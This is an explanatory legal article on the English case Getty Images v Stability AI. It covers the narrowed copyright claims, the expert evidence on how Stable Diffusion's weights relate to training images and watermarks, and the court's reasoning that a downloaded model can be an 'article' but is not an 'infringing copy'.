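# Getty Images v Stability AI: is the Stable Diffusion model an infringing copy under UK copyright law?

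## What did Getty sue over, and what was left to decide?

*Getty Images v Stability AI* is an English court case about Stable Diffusion, an AI model that produces pictures from written descriptions, and the photographs used to train it. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith in the High Court dismissed the claim that Stability AI had infringed Getty Images' copyright by making the model available in Britain. She held that an intangible model can be an "article" under the UK copyright statute, but that Stable Diffusion is not an "infringing copy" because it does not store or reproduce any of Getty's works and never has. Getty won a small part of its separate trade mark claim.

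The High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* [2025] EWHC 2863 (Ch) was the UK's first court decision on generative AI and copyright, according to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. Many people had hoped it would settle whether a developer may train a model on copyright works without permission, but during the trial Getty dropped the claims that raised that question. One intellectual property lawyer told Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*, that the country still had no "meaningful verdict" on it. The judge's decision was narrower and depended on the wording of the statute.

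### Getty, Stability and the model

Getty Images licenses photographs, video and illustrations to newspapers, advertising agencies, banks and other customers in more than 200 countries. The business dates from 1995 and includes the stock-image company iStock. Anyone can browse the hundreds of millions of items on its websites, but every preview has a translucent grey banner across it with the Getty Images or iStock name, and only customers who take a licence get a version without the banner. Most items also have captions, some long and detailed, which makes the collection attractive to developers who train models on pictures paired with text. Five of the six claimants belonged to the Getty group. The sixth was the company of Thomas Barwick, a photographer with about 35,000 still images on Getty's sites.

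Stable Diffusion began as academic research outside Stability AI, an English company registered in November 2019. CompVis, a research group headed by Björn Ommer at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and at Heidelberg, developed the method with Patrick Esser of the company Runway and published it in December 2021. Robin Rombach co-wrote the paper. The design was a latent diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from compressed representations of images, which takes less computing power than working on every pixel. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, agreed with Rombach that Stability would give two CompVis researchers access to a cluster of Amazon servers outside the UK, where they trained the first version of Stable Diffusion. Rombach joined Stability as head of research that autumn, based in Germany.

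A neural network of this kind is a very large calculation with many adjustable numbers, called the model weights, which start out random. In training, the software takes a picture, compresses it, adds noise, has the network predict the noise, and then adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction less wrong. It repeats this across an enormous number of pictures. Running the finished network is called inference. A user types a description, and the network starts from an image of pure noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture matching the description is left. Inference needs the weights but none of the training pictures (paras 5 to 7).

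The training images came from LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web image addresses with captions, which the German non-profit LAION compiled from a public archive of the web. Training on the list requires downloading the image at each address. According to Stability, the training process stored these downloads on Amazon's servers and then made temporary copies in the memory of the training processors (para 48). Nobody disputed that this involves copying. Stability accepted that at least some of the images came from Getty's websites, and for the purposes of the case it admitted that one of the LAION subsets covered about 12.3 million Getty items (para 749). The judge declined to find how many of those items any version of Stable Diffusion was trained on, because filters could have removed some before training began.

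Stable Diffusion is the name of a series, and the versions had different fates in court.

| Version | Release | Could users download the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| v1.1 to v1.4 ("v1.x") | August 2022 | Yes, from CompVis pages; Stability also ran a hosted service |
| v2.0 and v2.1 ("v2.x") | November and December 2022 | Yes, from Stability's own pages |
| XL | April to November 2023 | Yes, except for the first test release |
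| v1.6 | About November 2023 | No, hosted service only |

A hosted service runs the model on the provider's servers, so the user sends a prompt and gets back a picture but never receives the weights. Stability's hosted service was called DreamStudio, and Stability also let developers connect their own applications to the model. By mid-October 2022 the technology news site TechCrunch was reporting more than 200,000 downloads of the open version, while Mostaque put DreamStudio's users at more than 1.5 million (para 38).

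Getty's remaining copyright claim over v1.x depended on who had published it. The weights first appeared on CompVis pages at GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Getty pointed to messages in which Mostaque wrote of "our" model and to Stability's own announcements, which linked to those pages. The judge read the same documents as evidence of a collaboration in which CompVis released its own work and Stability paid for computing and publicity. She held that linking to the weights showed people where they were, which is different from making them available (para 122). Getty had accepted that this finding would defeat its claim over v1.x. Nobody could download v1.6, so the claim could now cover only v2.x and the downloadable XL releases.

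### Copying in Britain and dealing in copies made abroad

Copyright is territorial, so a British copyright covers only what people do in the United Kingdom. Whether someone may copy the same photograph in Oregon depends on American law. In the UK, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (CDPA) reserves certain acts to the copyright owner, including copying the work. Anyone who does one of these acts in the UK without permission commits primary infringement, even if they did not know the work was protected.

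Suppose that a factory abroad presses ten thousand CDs of a British band's album without permission. The CDPA does not apply to the factory, but it prevents pirates from freely supplying the British market from abroad by making people further down the chain liable. An importer who brings the discs into Britain to sell them, or a shop that stocks them, commits secondary infringement under sections 22 and 23. They are liable, even though they copied nothing, if they know or have reason to believe that the discs are infringing copies. Under section 27, an imported disc is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, as it plainly would have here.

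Getty made both kinds of claim. DLA Piper (2025) summarised the first as infringement by copying under section 17 of the CDPA, alleging that Stability had downloaded and stored Getty's images on servers or computers in the UK while developing and training the model. This claim required the copying to have taken place in the UK. The second claim treated the finished model weights as an infringing copy imported into the UK.

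### From the claim form to the trial

Getty issued its claim on 16 January 2023. It alleged primary copyright infringement in the training of the model and in the model's outputs, some of which it said reproduced substantial parts of its photographs. It also alleged secondary copyright infringement, trade mark infringement, passing off (a misrepresentation that trades on someone else's reputation) and infringement of database right, which protects the investment in assembling a collection of material.

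In July 2023, before filing a defence, Stability asked the court to throw out the training claim and the secondary infringement claim without a trial. It argued against the training claim on the ground that all its training computers had been in two American data centres. Getty had no inside knowledge of where the work took place and could only ask the court to infer that some of it happened in the UK. The law firm Reed Smith noted that only one paragraph of Getty's pleaded case tied the training to the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Getty Images v Stability AI* quotes the judge's remark in December 2023 that, had this been the trial, Stability's evidence would have given "strong support" to a finding that no training or development took place in the UK. But at that stage Getty only had to show a real prospect of success. Stability's chief executive had said that no employee worked on training or development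 from the UK, but some documents from the time seemed inconsistent with that, and disclosure of Stability's internal records might resolve the question. The judge let both claims go to trial and left the meaning of "article" to be argued there in full.

The case narrowed before trial. In April 2024 the court ordered a first trial on liability alone. In January 2025 Stability defeated an attempt by Barwick's company to sue on behalf of the other photographers who had licensed work exclusively to Getty, probably more than 50,000 of them. The parties then agreed to try the case on sample works, because proving ownership of millions of photographs one at a time was not feasible. They used 28 samples for the secondary infringement claim, and before the trial opened Stability agreed not to contest that 17 of them had been used to train v1.4, v2.x and XL (para 58).

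Disclosure produced about 9,000 documents, but they did not save Getty's training claim. In April 2025 Getty tried to use them by serving a new 28-page statement of what it said Stability had done in Britain. The judge dealt with it on 1 May, less than six weeks before the trial, in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Getty's counsel presented the document as a voluntary aid that added no new allegations, but the judge disagreed. She said Getty had until then pleaded "little more than a placeholder case", which had been fair enough before disclosure, when Stability held all the information. But Getty had never specified which development activities in the UK were supposed to infringe, and the new statement brought in datasets, software and individuals that were not in the existing case. Stability could not have answered it in time. *Getty Images sees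 most late filings blocked* (Hersey, 2025) reported that she rejected most of it.

So when the trial began on 9 June 2025, Getty was relying on an inference that training had taken place in the UK, and it had limited scope to find stronger evidence. The trial ran until 30 June, and the court heard 19 witnesses.

### The claims Getty abandoned

Getty told Stability AI on 20 June that it was dropping several claims, and this became public on 25 June as closing arguments began. In its written argument, quoted by Newsday, Getty called this a "pragmatic decision" taken after the witnesses and experts had given evidence. The judge set out the reasons at paragraph 9 of the judgment.

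Getty abandoned the training claim because it accepted that there was no evidence of training or development in the UK. Stability's evidence had gaps too. One of its witnesses agreed in cross-examination that the search for laptops available to the company in Britain had been flawed, and Stability decided not to call Richard Vencu, who had worked on its training infrastructure, a day before he was due to appear. But Getty had to prove that some training or development had happened in the UK. Before the trial started, according to Stability's solicitors, Getty had already dropped the allegation that the final training runs took place there. The judge also described Getty's concession more strongly, as an acceptance that training did not happen in the UK (para 18), but she made no finding of her own about where it happened, and Stability had not asked for one (para 48).

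Getty dropped its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced the pictures Getty said infringed its copyright. A court order would have given Getty little more than that. Stait, Gaspar and colleagues (2025), in *A win for AI developers?*, suggest that weaknesses in the claim also played a part: Getty was down to 13 representative works at the start of the trial, Stability still disputed who owned them, and the witnesses had given the claim little support. These are inferences by outside lawyers, but they fit Getty's letter of 20 June, which attributed the decision to the effect of the oral evidence. The database claim depended on the other two, so it ended with them.

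Six months later the parties returned to court over whether the abandoned claims should be dismissed or treated as discontinued. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), decided on 16 December 2025, the High Court judge dismissed them. Getty had pressed them through the whole of the evidence "at vast expense" before accepting that they could not succeed. The judge also required the order to state that the claims had been "fought all the way to closing submissions and then abandoned", so that nobody could later suggest, in Britain or abroad, that the court had ruled on them. This mattered abroad because Getty was also suing Stability in the United States, first in Delaware and, from August 2025, in California, where the training of the model is directly at issue.

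The English case did not decide whether copying photographs to train a model in Britain would infringe copyright, or whether a picture generated by Stable Diffusion could infringe the copyright in a photograph. Getty said afterwards that it had spent millions of pounds to get this far against one company, and blamed the fact that developers have no duty to disclose what they train on and where. The history of the training claim gives that complaint some support, because Getty needed more than two years and thousands of documents to establish that it could not show where the training was done.

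### The trade mark result

Getty did slightly better on its watermarks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had been trained on so many pictures with Getty's watermarks that they sometimes reproduced a distorted version in new images. The judge found infringement by iStock watermarks from v1.x, where users had reached the model through Stability's own hosted services, and by Getty Images watermarks from v2.x (para 758). The second finding rests on one picture of a Japanese temple garden. There was no evidence that any UK user had produced such a watermark with XL or v1.6, and the wider claim that the watermarks damaged or exploited Getty's reputation failed. The judge left passing off undecided, as neither side wanted to argue it further, and refused additional damages. She described her findings as "both historic and extremely limited in scope" (para 757). "Historic" here means that they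 concern the past, and Stability had retired all the relevant models by December 2025. Getty still called the result a significant win, because the judge held the company that supplied the model responsible for the watermarks. Stability had argued that the user was responsible.

### What was left of the copyright claim

With the primary infringement claims gone, Getty's copyright case came down to secondary infringement, which covers importing and distributing infringing copies. Getty argued that the relevant article was the set of model weights. Making the weights meant exposing them repeatedly to the training pictures, which required copies of Getty's photographs. Getty said this would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK, so the weights were an infringing copy under section 27(3) of the CDPA even though they came from abroad. It also said that people in Britain imported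 the weights by downloading them, and that Stability distributed them in the course of business through Hugging Face (paras 544 and 549). Getty also had to show that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that the weights were an infringing copy.

In a large concession, Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion is a copy of any of its works or that the model stores copies of them (para 11). The experts on both sides agreed that a model like this can sometimes memorise a training image, meaning that it retains the image well enough to output a near-identical version, but there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's photographs (para 559). Getty argued that it did not need such evidence because, on its reading of the Act, whether the model was an infringing copy depended on how its weights came to exist, not on what they contained.

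This claim did not require Getty to prove, photograph by photograph, what training had left in the model's weights, and Getty could argue it on facts that Stability largely accepted. But the claim depended entirely on a few words of a 1988 statute. Getty needed "article" to cover something delivered over the internet with no disc, and it needed an object to count as an "infringing copy" merely because someone made copies while producing it. The second question does not arise with a pirated CD, because the CD contains the songs. Stability disputed both points. The judge agreed with Getty about "article" and with Stability about "infringing copy". Getty's challenge to the second ruling went to the Court of Appeal in 2026 and is the subject of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

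## What did the court learn about what the model weights hold?

The judge thought she had to establish "what Stable Diffusion actually is" (para 553) before deciding whether the model could be an infringing copy, even though Getty's argument did not depend on what the model weights contain. She therefore explained how training changes the weights and how the trained network produces an image before turning to the statute.

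Two professors supplied most of this evidence. Getty called Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, who works on digital forensics and image analysis. Stability called Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg, who is known for creating the U-Net, the type of network that removes the noise in Stable Diffusion. They agreed on nearly everything. Shortly before the trial closed, the judge asked them to write a joint summary of the technology, the Agreed Technical Primer, and she drew on it in her own account (para 95). She agreed with Getty that Brox's instructions had been deficient because he had not seen some material relevant to his opinions, but she found his answers in cross-examination cogent and technically sound (para 94).

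### From a photograph to a change in the weights

Training began with downloading the pictures on LAION's list. The file stored on Amazon's servers and the temporary copy in the processors' memory are both complete copies of each picture (para 556). The stored file remains available for later rounds of training.

The software then compresses the picture using a separate network called an encoder. A digital image has three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. The encoder turns these into a smaller set called a latent. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, it divides the height and width by eight and keeps four numbers for each position in the smaller grid. The latent of a 512 by 512 picture is therefore 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many as in the original.

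A matching decoder turns a latent back into a picture. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) designed the encoder and decoder to discard only fine detail that people barely notice, so the decoded picture looks much like the original. For practical purposes, the latent of a photograph is that photograph in compressed form. The judge did not have to decide whether it is also legally a copy. The latent is part of the data that the software feeds to the network, separate from the weights.

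Next, the software picks a noise level at random and mixes that much noise into the latent. At a low level the decoder could still recover a recognisable photograph. At the highest level almost nothing of the photograph is left. The network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption, and it has to predict the noise. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction is. In the form that Rombach and colleagues give for pictures with captions, with the notation slightly simplified, it reads:

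$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y))\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

- $z$ is the latent of a training picture and $y$ is its caption.
- $t$ is the noise level, a whole number between 1 and some maximum $T$.
- $\epsilon$ is the noise that the software adds. It consists of random numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve), one for each number in the latent.
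- $z_t$ is the noisy latent that results.
- $\tau(y)$ is the caption after a text encoder has turned it into numbers.
- $\theta$ stands for the model weights, and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))$ is the noise that the network predicts with those weights.
- The double bars and the squares mean: subtract the prediction from the real noise, square each difference and add up the results.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the pictures, captions, noise samples and noise levels.

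Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the rest of the network. But for the first version of Stable Diffusion, the developers used a ready-made text encoder and left it unchanged, so training altered only the network that predicts the noise.

The formula compares the noise the network predicts with the noise that was added to the picture. The original photograph still matters because the noisy latent is a mixture of picture and noise in known proportions, so anyone who knows the noise can subtract it and recover the picture. The experts explained in the primer that the network has to predict the noise so that it "can recreate the content that is destroyed" (para 555). The formula also doesn't favour general patterns over the recall of particular photographs. A network with unlimited capacity could reach a very low loss by retaining every training picture, but in practice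 its limited capacity has to be shared among a vast number of pictures.

The software reduces the loss using stochastic gradient descent. For every weight, it calculates whether a small increase or decrease would improve the prediction, and by how much. Together, these results form the gradient. The software adds up the gradients for a group of pictures, called a batch, then moves all the weights one small step. It repeats this with new batches until it has gone through the whole dataset, which completes one epoch, and may then start again. CompVis used batches of 2,048 pictures, so each photograph was only one of many influences on a step, and the others might push the same weight the opposite way. The experts concluded that a single picture has only a limited effect, and that training progresses most efficiently when many pictures agree on a pattern (para 555).

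The figures in the model card show roughly how often a picture came up in training. The developers first trained v1.1 for 237,000 steps on the English-language part of LAION-5B, which has roughly two billion pictures. At 2,048 pictures a step, that is about 485 million, so most of the collection never came up at that stage. They then ran 194,000 steps on a subset of 170 million high-resolution pictures, enough to go through it about 2.3 times. A photograph with one entry in that subset would have come up two or three times, and one with 500 entries, because 500 websites had used it, more than a thousand times.

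### The size of the file

Brox told the court that diffusion models do not store their training data. They learn "the statistics of patterns" that go with the concepts in the captions, and sample from what they have learned to produce a new picture (para 554). Photographs with "beach" in the caption, for example, tend to have a horizontal line with blue above it and something pale below. Training adjusts the weights so that the network leaves arrangements like this when it removes noise. Because each picture starts from random noise, the same prompt can produce many different beaches. If the user fixes the starting noise, the network produces practically the same picture each time. Getty did not challenge this evidence, and the judge accepted it.

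Brox concluded from a size comparison that the weights could not possibly store all the training images. The LAION-5B dataset takes up around 220 terabytes when downloaded, about 64,000 times more than the 3.44-gigabyte file containing the weights of v1.1 to v1.4. CompVis describes the noise-predicting network as having 860 million weights, which accounts for the file size at four bytes per weight.

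The file averages about 0.6 bytes for each of the 5.85 billion pictures. That is less than five bits, roughly enough to record one letter of the alphabet. No compression method could rebuild billions of different photographs from so little data.

Brox used the size of the full dataset, although the developers had trained on subsets of it. The subsets together list about three billion pictures (para 47), which raises the average to a little over one byte per picture. Even if the whole file were devoted to the 170 million high-resolution pictures, it would hold only about 20 bytes for each. Both figures are far too small for the weights to contain the training collection.

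Whatever the average per picture, however, the weights could still hold almost nothing about nearly every picture and a great deal about a few. The following calculation is only an illustration and was not in evidence at the trial. The latent of one 512-pixel picture has 16,384 numbers, which take up about 33 kilobytes at two bytes each. A hundred such latents would take up 3.3 megabytes, or about 0.1% of the file.

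By the same calculation, the 17 Getty sample works that Stability agreed not to contest as training images would take up less than 0.02% of the file. The 12.3 million Getty items in the LAION subset would need about 400 gigabytes, more than a hundred times the size of the file. The file is therefore too small to hold Getty's collection at this quality, but its size does not show whether it holds a particular photograph.

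This compares quantities and does not describe how a network retains anything. The weights have no separate place to store a latent, as a disk has for a file. If a network retains a picture, the information is likely to be spread over many weights that also help to produce other pictures. That makes it hard to find by inspecting the weights, and the obvious way to look for it is to run the model and compare its output with the training data.

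The experts' joint statement is consistent with these limits. They agreed that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images" (para 555). This leaves open the possibility that the weights store some images indirectly, which the experts went on to discuss.

### Memorised pictures

A network is useful only if it works on prompts and noise not used in its training, an ability the experts called generalisation. Engineers try to avoid the opposite, overfitting, in which a network uses its weights to memorise individual training pictures and so performs very well on those pictures but badly on anything new. The experts said that a large network can generalise and memorise at the same time, with most of its weights representing general patterns and some holding individual pictures (para 558).

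They thought the main cause was duplication, which can happen because the same picture appears many times in the dataset or because the developers run too many epochs. The risk is greater for outliers, pictures that have little in common with the rest, because the network cannot represent them well through patterns they share with other pictures. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures that are distinct from its training examples, nearly identical to one of them, or derived from one in part or in whole.

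In the model card released with Stable Diffusion v1.1, the developers at CompVis said they had taken no additional measures to remove duplicates from the dataset and had observed "some degree of memorization" for duplicated images. Researchers have also recovered training images from Stable Diffusion in published experiments, and the experts discussed one of these experiments in their reports.

This evidence is difficult to reconcile with the judge's general statement that "the model itself does not store training data" (para 7), which she repeated at paragraph 552 as something the experts agreed on. When a user runs the model, the output depends only on the prompt, the random starting noise and the weights. A short caption cannot specify a photograph in detail, and random noise contains no information about it. If the output is nearly identical to a training photograph, most of the detail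 must have come from the weights.

The weights can "store" the photograph without containing an image file. Nobody can see the picture without running the network, but a compressed file also needs software to turn it back into a picture. The statement in paragraph 7 is sound if it means that the model does not carry its training dataset with it, but too broad if it means that the weights retain no individual picture. Whether a retained picture would make the weights a copy in law is a separate question about the meaning of "infringing copy".

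The judge quoted the experts at length on memorisation, then explained why it did not help Getty. Getty had made a concession about copies in the model, and it also did not suggest that training had given any particular work priority. She found no evidence that the model had memorised a Getty work through over-exposure to it, or that any image was derived from one (para 559).

This finding reflects what was proved in a case where Getty had chosen not to argue the point, not a search showing that the model had memorised none of Getty's millions of photographs. One of Stability's solicitors had given evidence that might have mattered here, about pictures in the LAION dataset with similar content to three of the sample photographs, but the judge treated it as no longer relevant once the claims had narrowed (para 83). She also did not rule on the pictures that Getty had generated for its abandoned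 claim over outputs. In the trade mark part of the judgment she appears to leave them as a possible exception, saying that "aside from" those images there is no evidence of the model producing distorted versions of photographs it had copied (para 526). That is a little more cautious than the flat statement in paragraph 559.

The judgment does not contain the facts needed to estimate how likely it is that Stable Diffusion memorised a Getty photograph. On the experts' account, the model is unlikely to have memorised a photograph that only ever appeared on Getty's own site, and more likely to have memorised a famous news picture that hundreds of newspapers licensed and published. To know more, someone would have to count the duplicates of particular works in the filtered training data and then try to make the model reproduce them.

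### Why the model draws Getty's watermarks

Some versions of the model had plainly retained the watermark from Getty's websites. The evidence for this comes from the trade mark part of the judgment, but it also helps explain what the weights hold.

Getty's previews show different subjects under almost the same grey banner. Each time a batch included some of them, the software adjusted the weights in response to both the photographs and the banner. The banner's effects tended to add up because it recurred, while the photographs' effects varied. The experts agreed that the distorted watermarks in the model's output came from these training pictures. They also thought it likely that the watermarked pictures and their captions were diverse. If the model had been trained many times on a single watermarked picture, it would have memorised the whole picture and not just the banner (para 145).

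The wording of the prompt also affects how often watermarks appear. In September 2022 Stability's chief executive received notice of a user's complaint that prompts containing "vector art" very often led to iStock watermarks (para 220). The iStock site offers vector illustrations, which can be enlarged without losing quality. In Getty's experiments "news photo" had a similar effect with the Getty Images watermark, and Brox said that the many news photographs on Getty's websites probably made this more likely (para 213). The loss formula helps to explain the connection. The network uses the caption, among other things, to predict the noise. If pictures with certain words in their captions often have a banner across the middle, the prediction improves when the network allows for a banner whenever those words appear.

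Farid worked with Getty's solicitors, who prompted the model with captions from Getty's websites, reworded captions and prompts of their own. They relied on 16 to 22 watermarked pictures from each of five versions, v1.2 to v2.1. They got no watermarks from XL and v1.6 in 2,600 attempts, although separate experiments for the abandoned outputs claim produced one watermarked picture from XL and three from v1.6 (paras 169 to 171). Stability took 1,000 prompts at random from a collection written by real users and generated 4,000 pictures with each of four versions, v1.4, v2.1, XL and v1.6, none of which had a watermark.

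The two sides' results are consistent because they were looking for different things. Getty's experiments, which Brox called "a proof of existence", showed that some prompts produce a watermark but did not measure how often ordinary users would see one. The experts agreed that Getty's prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were. Brox accepted that Stability's probably understated it, and that a million samples would have been better than a few thousand (para 198). A run of 4,000 pictures without a watermark cannot exclude a rate of one in 2,000. Stability's official channels were producing an estimated two million pictures a day by late 2023 (para 233), so a rate of one in 2,000 would have meant a thousand pictures with watermarks each day.

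The history of the model's versions supports the explanation that the watermarks came from the training data. The judge saw no evidence that anyone had filtered watermarked pictures out of the data for v1.1. For v1.2 the developers removed pictures that a detector rated more likely than not to have a watermark, but the detector was imperfect and the model still produced them. In February 2023 a Stability employee wrote in an internal chat that watermarks were in "half of the data". The following month a colleague reported that one test version of XL was producing a watermark "every other generation", but that they had not yet seen any from a newer one (para 220).

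The judge inferred that unprompted watermarks stopped being a problem for ordinary users once XL was released (para 223), by which time Stability was removing Getty's watermarked pictures from the training data. The versions also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not establish that removing the pictures caused the improvement. Staff also mentioned a "watermark killer", which the judge took to be a filter or some added function. The improvement is still consistent with the experts' evidence that the frequency of a watermark in the training data affects how likely the model is to draw it.

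The watermarks also show that "learned patterns" can be quite specific. In the v1.1 model card, CompVis lists as a limitation that the model "cannot render legible text", yet the judge saw v1.x pictures with the iStock name clearly visible across them. A general ability to spell would not explain this. The weights had retained the appearance of that particular lettering well enough for the network to draw it over new pictures, and the judge described this as a result of memorisation (para 145).

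The difference between learning statistics and retaining a picture depends partly on how often something recurs in the training data and how little it varies. A horizon appears in countless beach photographs but looks different each time, so the network learns a general arrangement. It learns something close to Getty's actual banner because the banner recurs with little variation. If the same photograph appears hundreds of times, the whole photograph is the recurring pattern, and the network may memorise it.

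For the same reason, a watermark in an output is weak evidence that the model has retained any of the photographs that carried it. A photograph that appeared twice in training could help the model learn the watermark even if the model retained almost nothing else from it. Getty's copyright claim was about photographs and films, and the watermark mattered only to its trade mark and passing off claims. The judge could therefore accept that some versions of Stable Diffusion had memorised the watermark and also find no evidence that any version had memorised a work protected by Getty's copyright.

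## Can a downloaded model be an "article"?

The secondary infringement rules in sections 22 and 23 of the CDPA apply only to dealings in an "article", a term the Act does not define. Section 22 covers importing an article, unless it is for the importer's private and domestic use. Section 23 covers possessing one in the course of a business, selling it, hiring it out, offering it for sale or hire, exhibiting it in public and distributing it.

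If an "article" must be a physical object, Getty's claim over the downloaded weights fails at the first step. The question has little to do with AI, because the same requirement would defeat a claim over a pirated novel or film delivered online. D Young & Co's *UK High Court AI technology infringement challenges* reports that when the court left the question for trial in 2023, it saw good policy reasons why "article" might cover intangible things.

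### The two readings

Stability relied first on ordinary usage. It cited the entry for "article" in Stroud's Judicial Dictionary, which collects examples from statutes and cases, and said that none of them covered intangible matter or abstract information (para 568). It said the verbs in sections 22 and 23 also suggested physical things, because people import goods and possess objects. In *LA Gear v Hi-Tec Sports*, a case about shoes, the judge had treated the importation as happening when the goods were "physically received" in the country. In *Your Response v Datateam*, the Court of Appeal had said that the common law draws "a sharp distinction between tangible and intangible property".

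Stability also pointed out that Parliament knew about electronic copies in 1988 and could have mentioned them in these sections. It cited the Act's provisions on unregistered designs in support, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI* by the law firm CMS (2025). If the judge still had doubts, Stability wanted her to read Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates.

Getty replied that "article" is a very general word, as in a news article or an article of the constitution. Its better argument relied on the words that follow "article" in the statute. Sections 22 and 23 refer to an article which is an infringing copy, and a copy can be electronic, since section 17(2) defines copying a work as reproducing it in any material form, including "storing the work in any medium by electronic means".

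### From "article" to cloud storage

The High Court judge found the dictionary definition of little help. She said that "article" on its own is "no more than a generic term for an object, item or thing", and that its meaning depends on the context (para 569). She gave newspaper articles and articles of faith as examples of intangible articles. These examples are weak, because the word there means a piece of writing or a point of doctrine, but her reasoning did not depend on them.

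She then reframed the question as whether an infringing copy can be intangible (para 570), because under sections 22 and 23 an infringing copy is something a person can import, possess or sell, whatever its form. If an infringing copy can be intangible, so can an article.

The judge turned to section 17 to answer this. Both sides agreed that in 1988 electronic storage meant a physical carrier, such as a floppy disk or magnetic tape. Today, she said, people can store copies in an intangible cloud "with no physical instantiation" (para 579). She thought the section's words "any medium" were broad enough to include the cloud.

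A statute from 1988 can cover later technology because courts treat legislation as "always speaking", a principle the Supreme Court restated in *News Corp v HMRC* in 2023. Courts read an Act in the light of changes since Parliament passed it, including inventions nobody could have foreseen, unless its words and purpose limit it to the circumstances of its time. Parliament could not realistically amend every statute each time circumstances changed.

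The principle has limits. In a 1981 passage that the House of Lords later approved, Lord Wilberforce said that an Act may cover new facts if they belong to the same "genus" as the facts Parliament was addressing. He said that courts should be much less willing to extend an Act to something different in kind, and that they cannot fill a gap by guessing what Parliament would have done. In Getty, the judge held that modern storage belongs to the same genus as older storage, and that including it served the Act's purpose of protecting copyright owners (para 580). Stability did not argue that the Act's meaning was fixed in 1988.

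The judge found support in *Austro-Mechana v Strato*, a 2022 ruling of the EU Court of Justice about the exception for private copying. The court held that saving a work to cloud storage is a reproduction of it (para 582). This helps to show that a file stored in the cloud is a copy, but not that a person can import one. She nevertheless concluded that an electronic copy in an intangible medium can be an infringing copy "and thus also" an article (para 583).

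Stability objected to that last step, arguing that the Act requires an infringing copy to be an article as well, so the word must add something, namely physical form. The judge thought this approached the statute "from the wrong end of the telescope" (para 584). On her reading, "article" adds almost nothing, and courts usually assume that Parliament chose its words for a reason. But section 27 explains when an article counts as an infringing copy, so the drafter needed a noun for the thing before anyone had decided whether it infringed, and may have chosen "article" just for that purpose.

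The judge dealt with the verbs "import" and "possess" more briefly. The shoe case concerned physical goods, and the cases on possession concerned common law claims over property, so neither determined what the words mean in the CDPA (para 585). This answers Stability's authorities but doesn't explain what it means to import something intangible. She later accepted that downloading the model to a computer in Britain would be enough (para 604).

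### Section 56(2) and Hansard

The two sides also disagreed about section 56(2), which covers second-hand electronic works. Suppose someone buys a program on terms that allow a backup copy, makes one, and then sells the program. If the terms don't deal with resale, the new owner takes over the right to use the program, and the Act treats any backup the seller keeps as an infringing copy. Section 27(6) includes such a backup in the definition of "infringing copy".

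Getty argued that section 56(2) showed an infringing copy could be electronic. Stability argued the opposite, saying Parliament had to deem the backup an infringing copy because it would not otherwise have been one. The judge agreed that this was a deeming provision, but said it was there because the seller had permission to make the backup, so its status after the sale would otherwise be unclear (para 589).

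That is a convincing answer to Stability, but it does little to help Getty, since a backup made in 1988 would have been on a disk. The wording of section 27(6) even helps Stability slightly, because it refers to "a copy" that the Act treats as infringing rather than an "article". If some infringing copies are not articles, the word "article" may actually limit what sections 22 and 23 cover.

The judge refused to consult Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Under the House of Lords decision in *Pepper v Hart*, a court may use parliamentary statements to interpret an Act only if its words are ambiguous or obscure, or lead to absurdity. She accepted that the meaning of "article" was "not entirely straightforward", but she could settle it by the usual methods and found no ambiguity (para 591). Stability suggested that she first read the debates to see whether they contradicted Getty,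 and then decide whether the Act was ambiguous. She rejected this as "reverse engineering". Under the authorities she quoted, people should be able to rely on the text of an Act without searching the debates (para 562).

She added that the extracts probably would not have helped Stability anyway. Parliamentary statements must be clear and unequivocal on the point in dispute, and these seemed to be mainly about broadcasts and cable programmes.

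### Is anything stored without a physical medium?

Files in cloud storage are on physical disks and chips in a data centre. According to the judgment, the training images were on Amazon's servers (para 556) and users download the model to a "local device" (para 604). With cloud storage, the customer no longer owns the disk and usually doesn't know which disk holds the file. Stability confused the issue by treating intangible storage as something invented after 1988 (para 581).

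Without this premise, the judge's argument from new technology is weaker. If storage is still physical, cloud storage is a new way of renting disks, and "any medium" covers it without the always speaking principle. Stability's narrow reading of "article" could also cover it, because the disk would be the article while it held an infringing copy. In *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about copies held briefly in a memory chip, the High Court treated the chip that way.

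But the narrow reading does not cover a download. If someone in Leeds downloads a file from a server in Oregon, the download puts a new copy on their laptop's drive, but no physical object containing a copy enters the country. Getty therefore needed the file itself to be the article, separately from any disk that held it. The judge later described the article as an "intangible record" of information that enters the UK (para 601).

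Her conclusion can stand without the statement about the cloud if the relevant change is in how people deliver copies. Most software now comes as a file rather than in a box, as it did in 1988. Sections 22 and 23 were meant to stop trade in infringing copies, and much of that trade has moved online. The judge came close to this argument at paragraph 590, where she said that limiting "article" to physical objects would deprive authors of protection when people deal electronically in electronic copies. CMS agreed with her on "article", because otherwise a model delivered on a USB stick could infringe while the same model sent over the internet could not.

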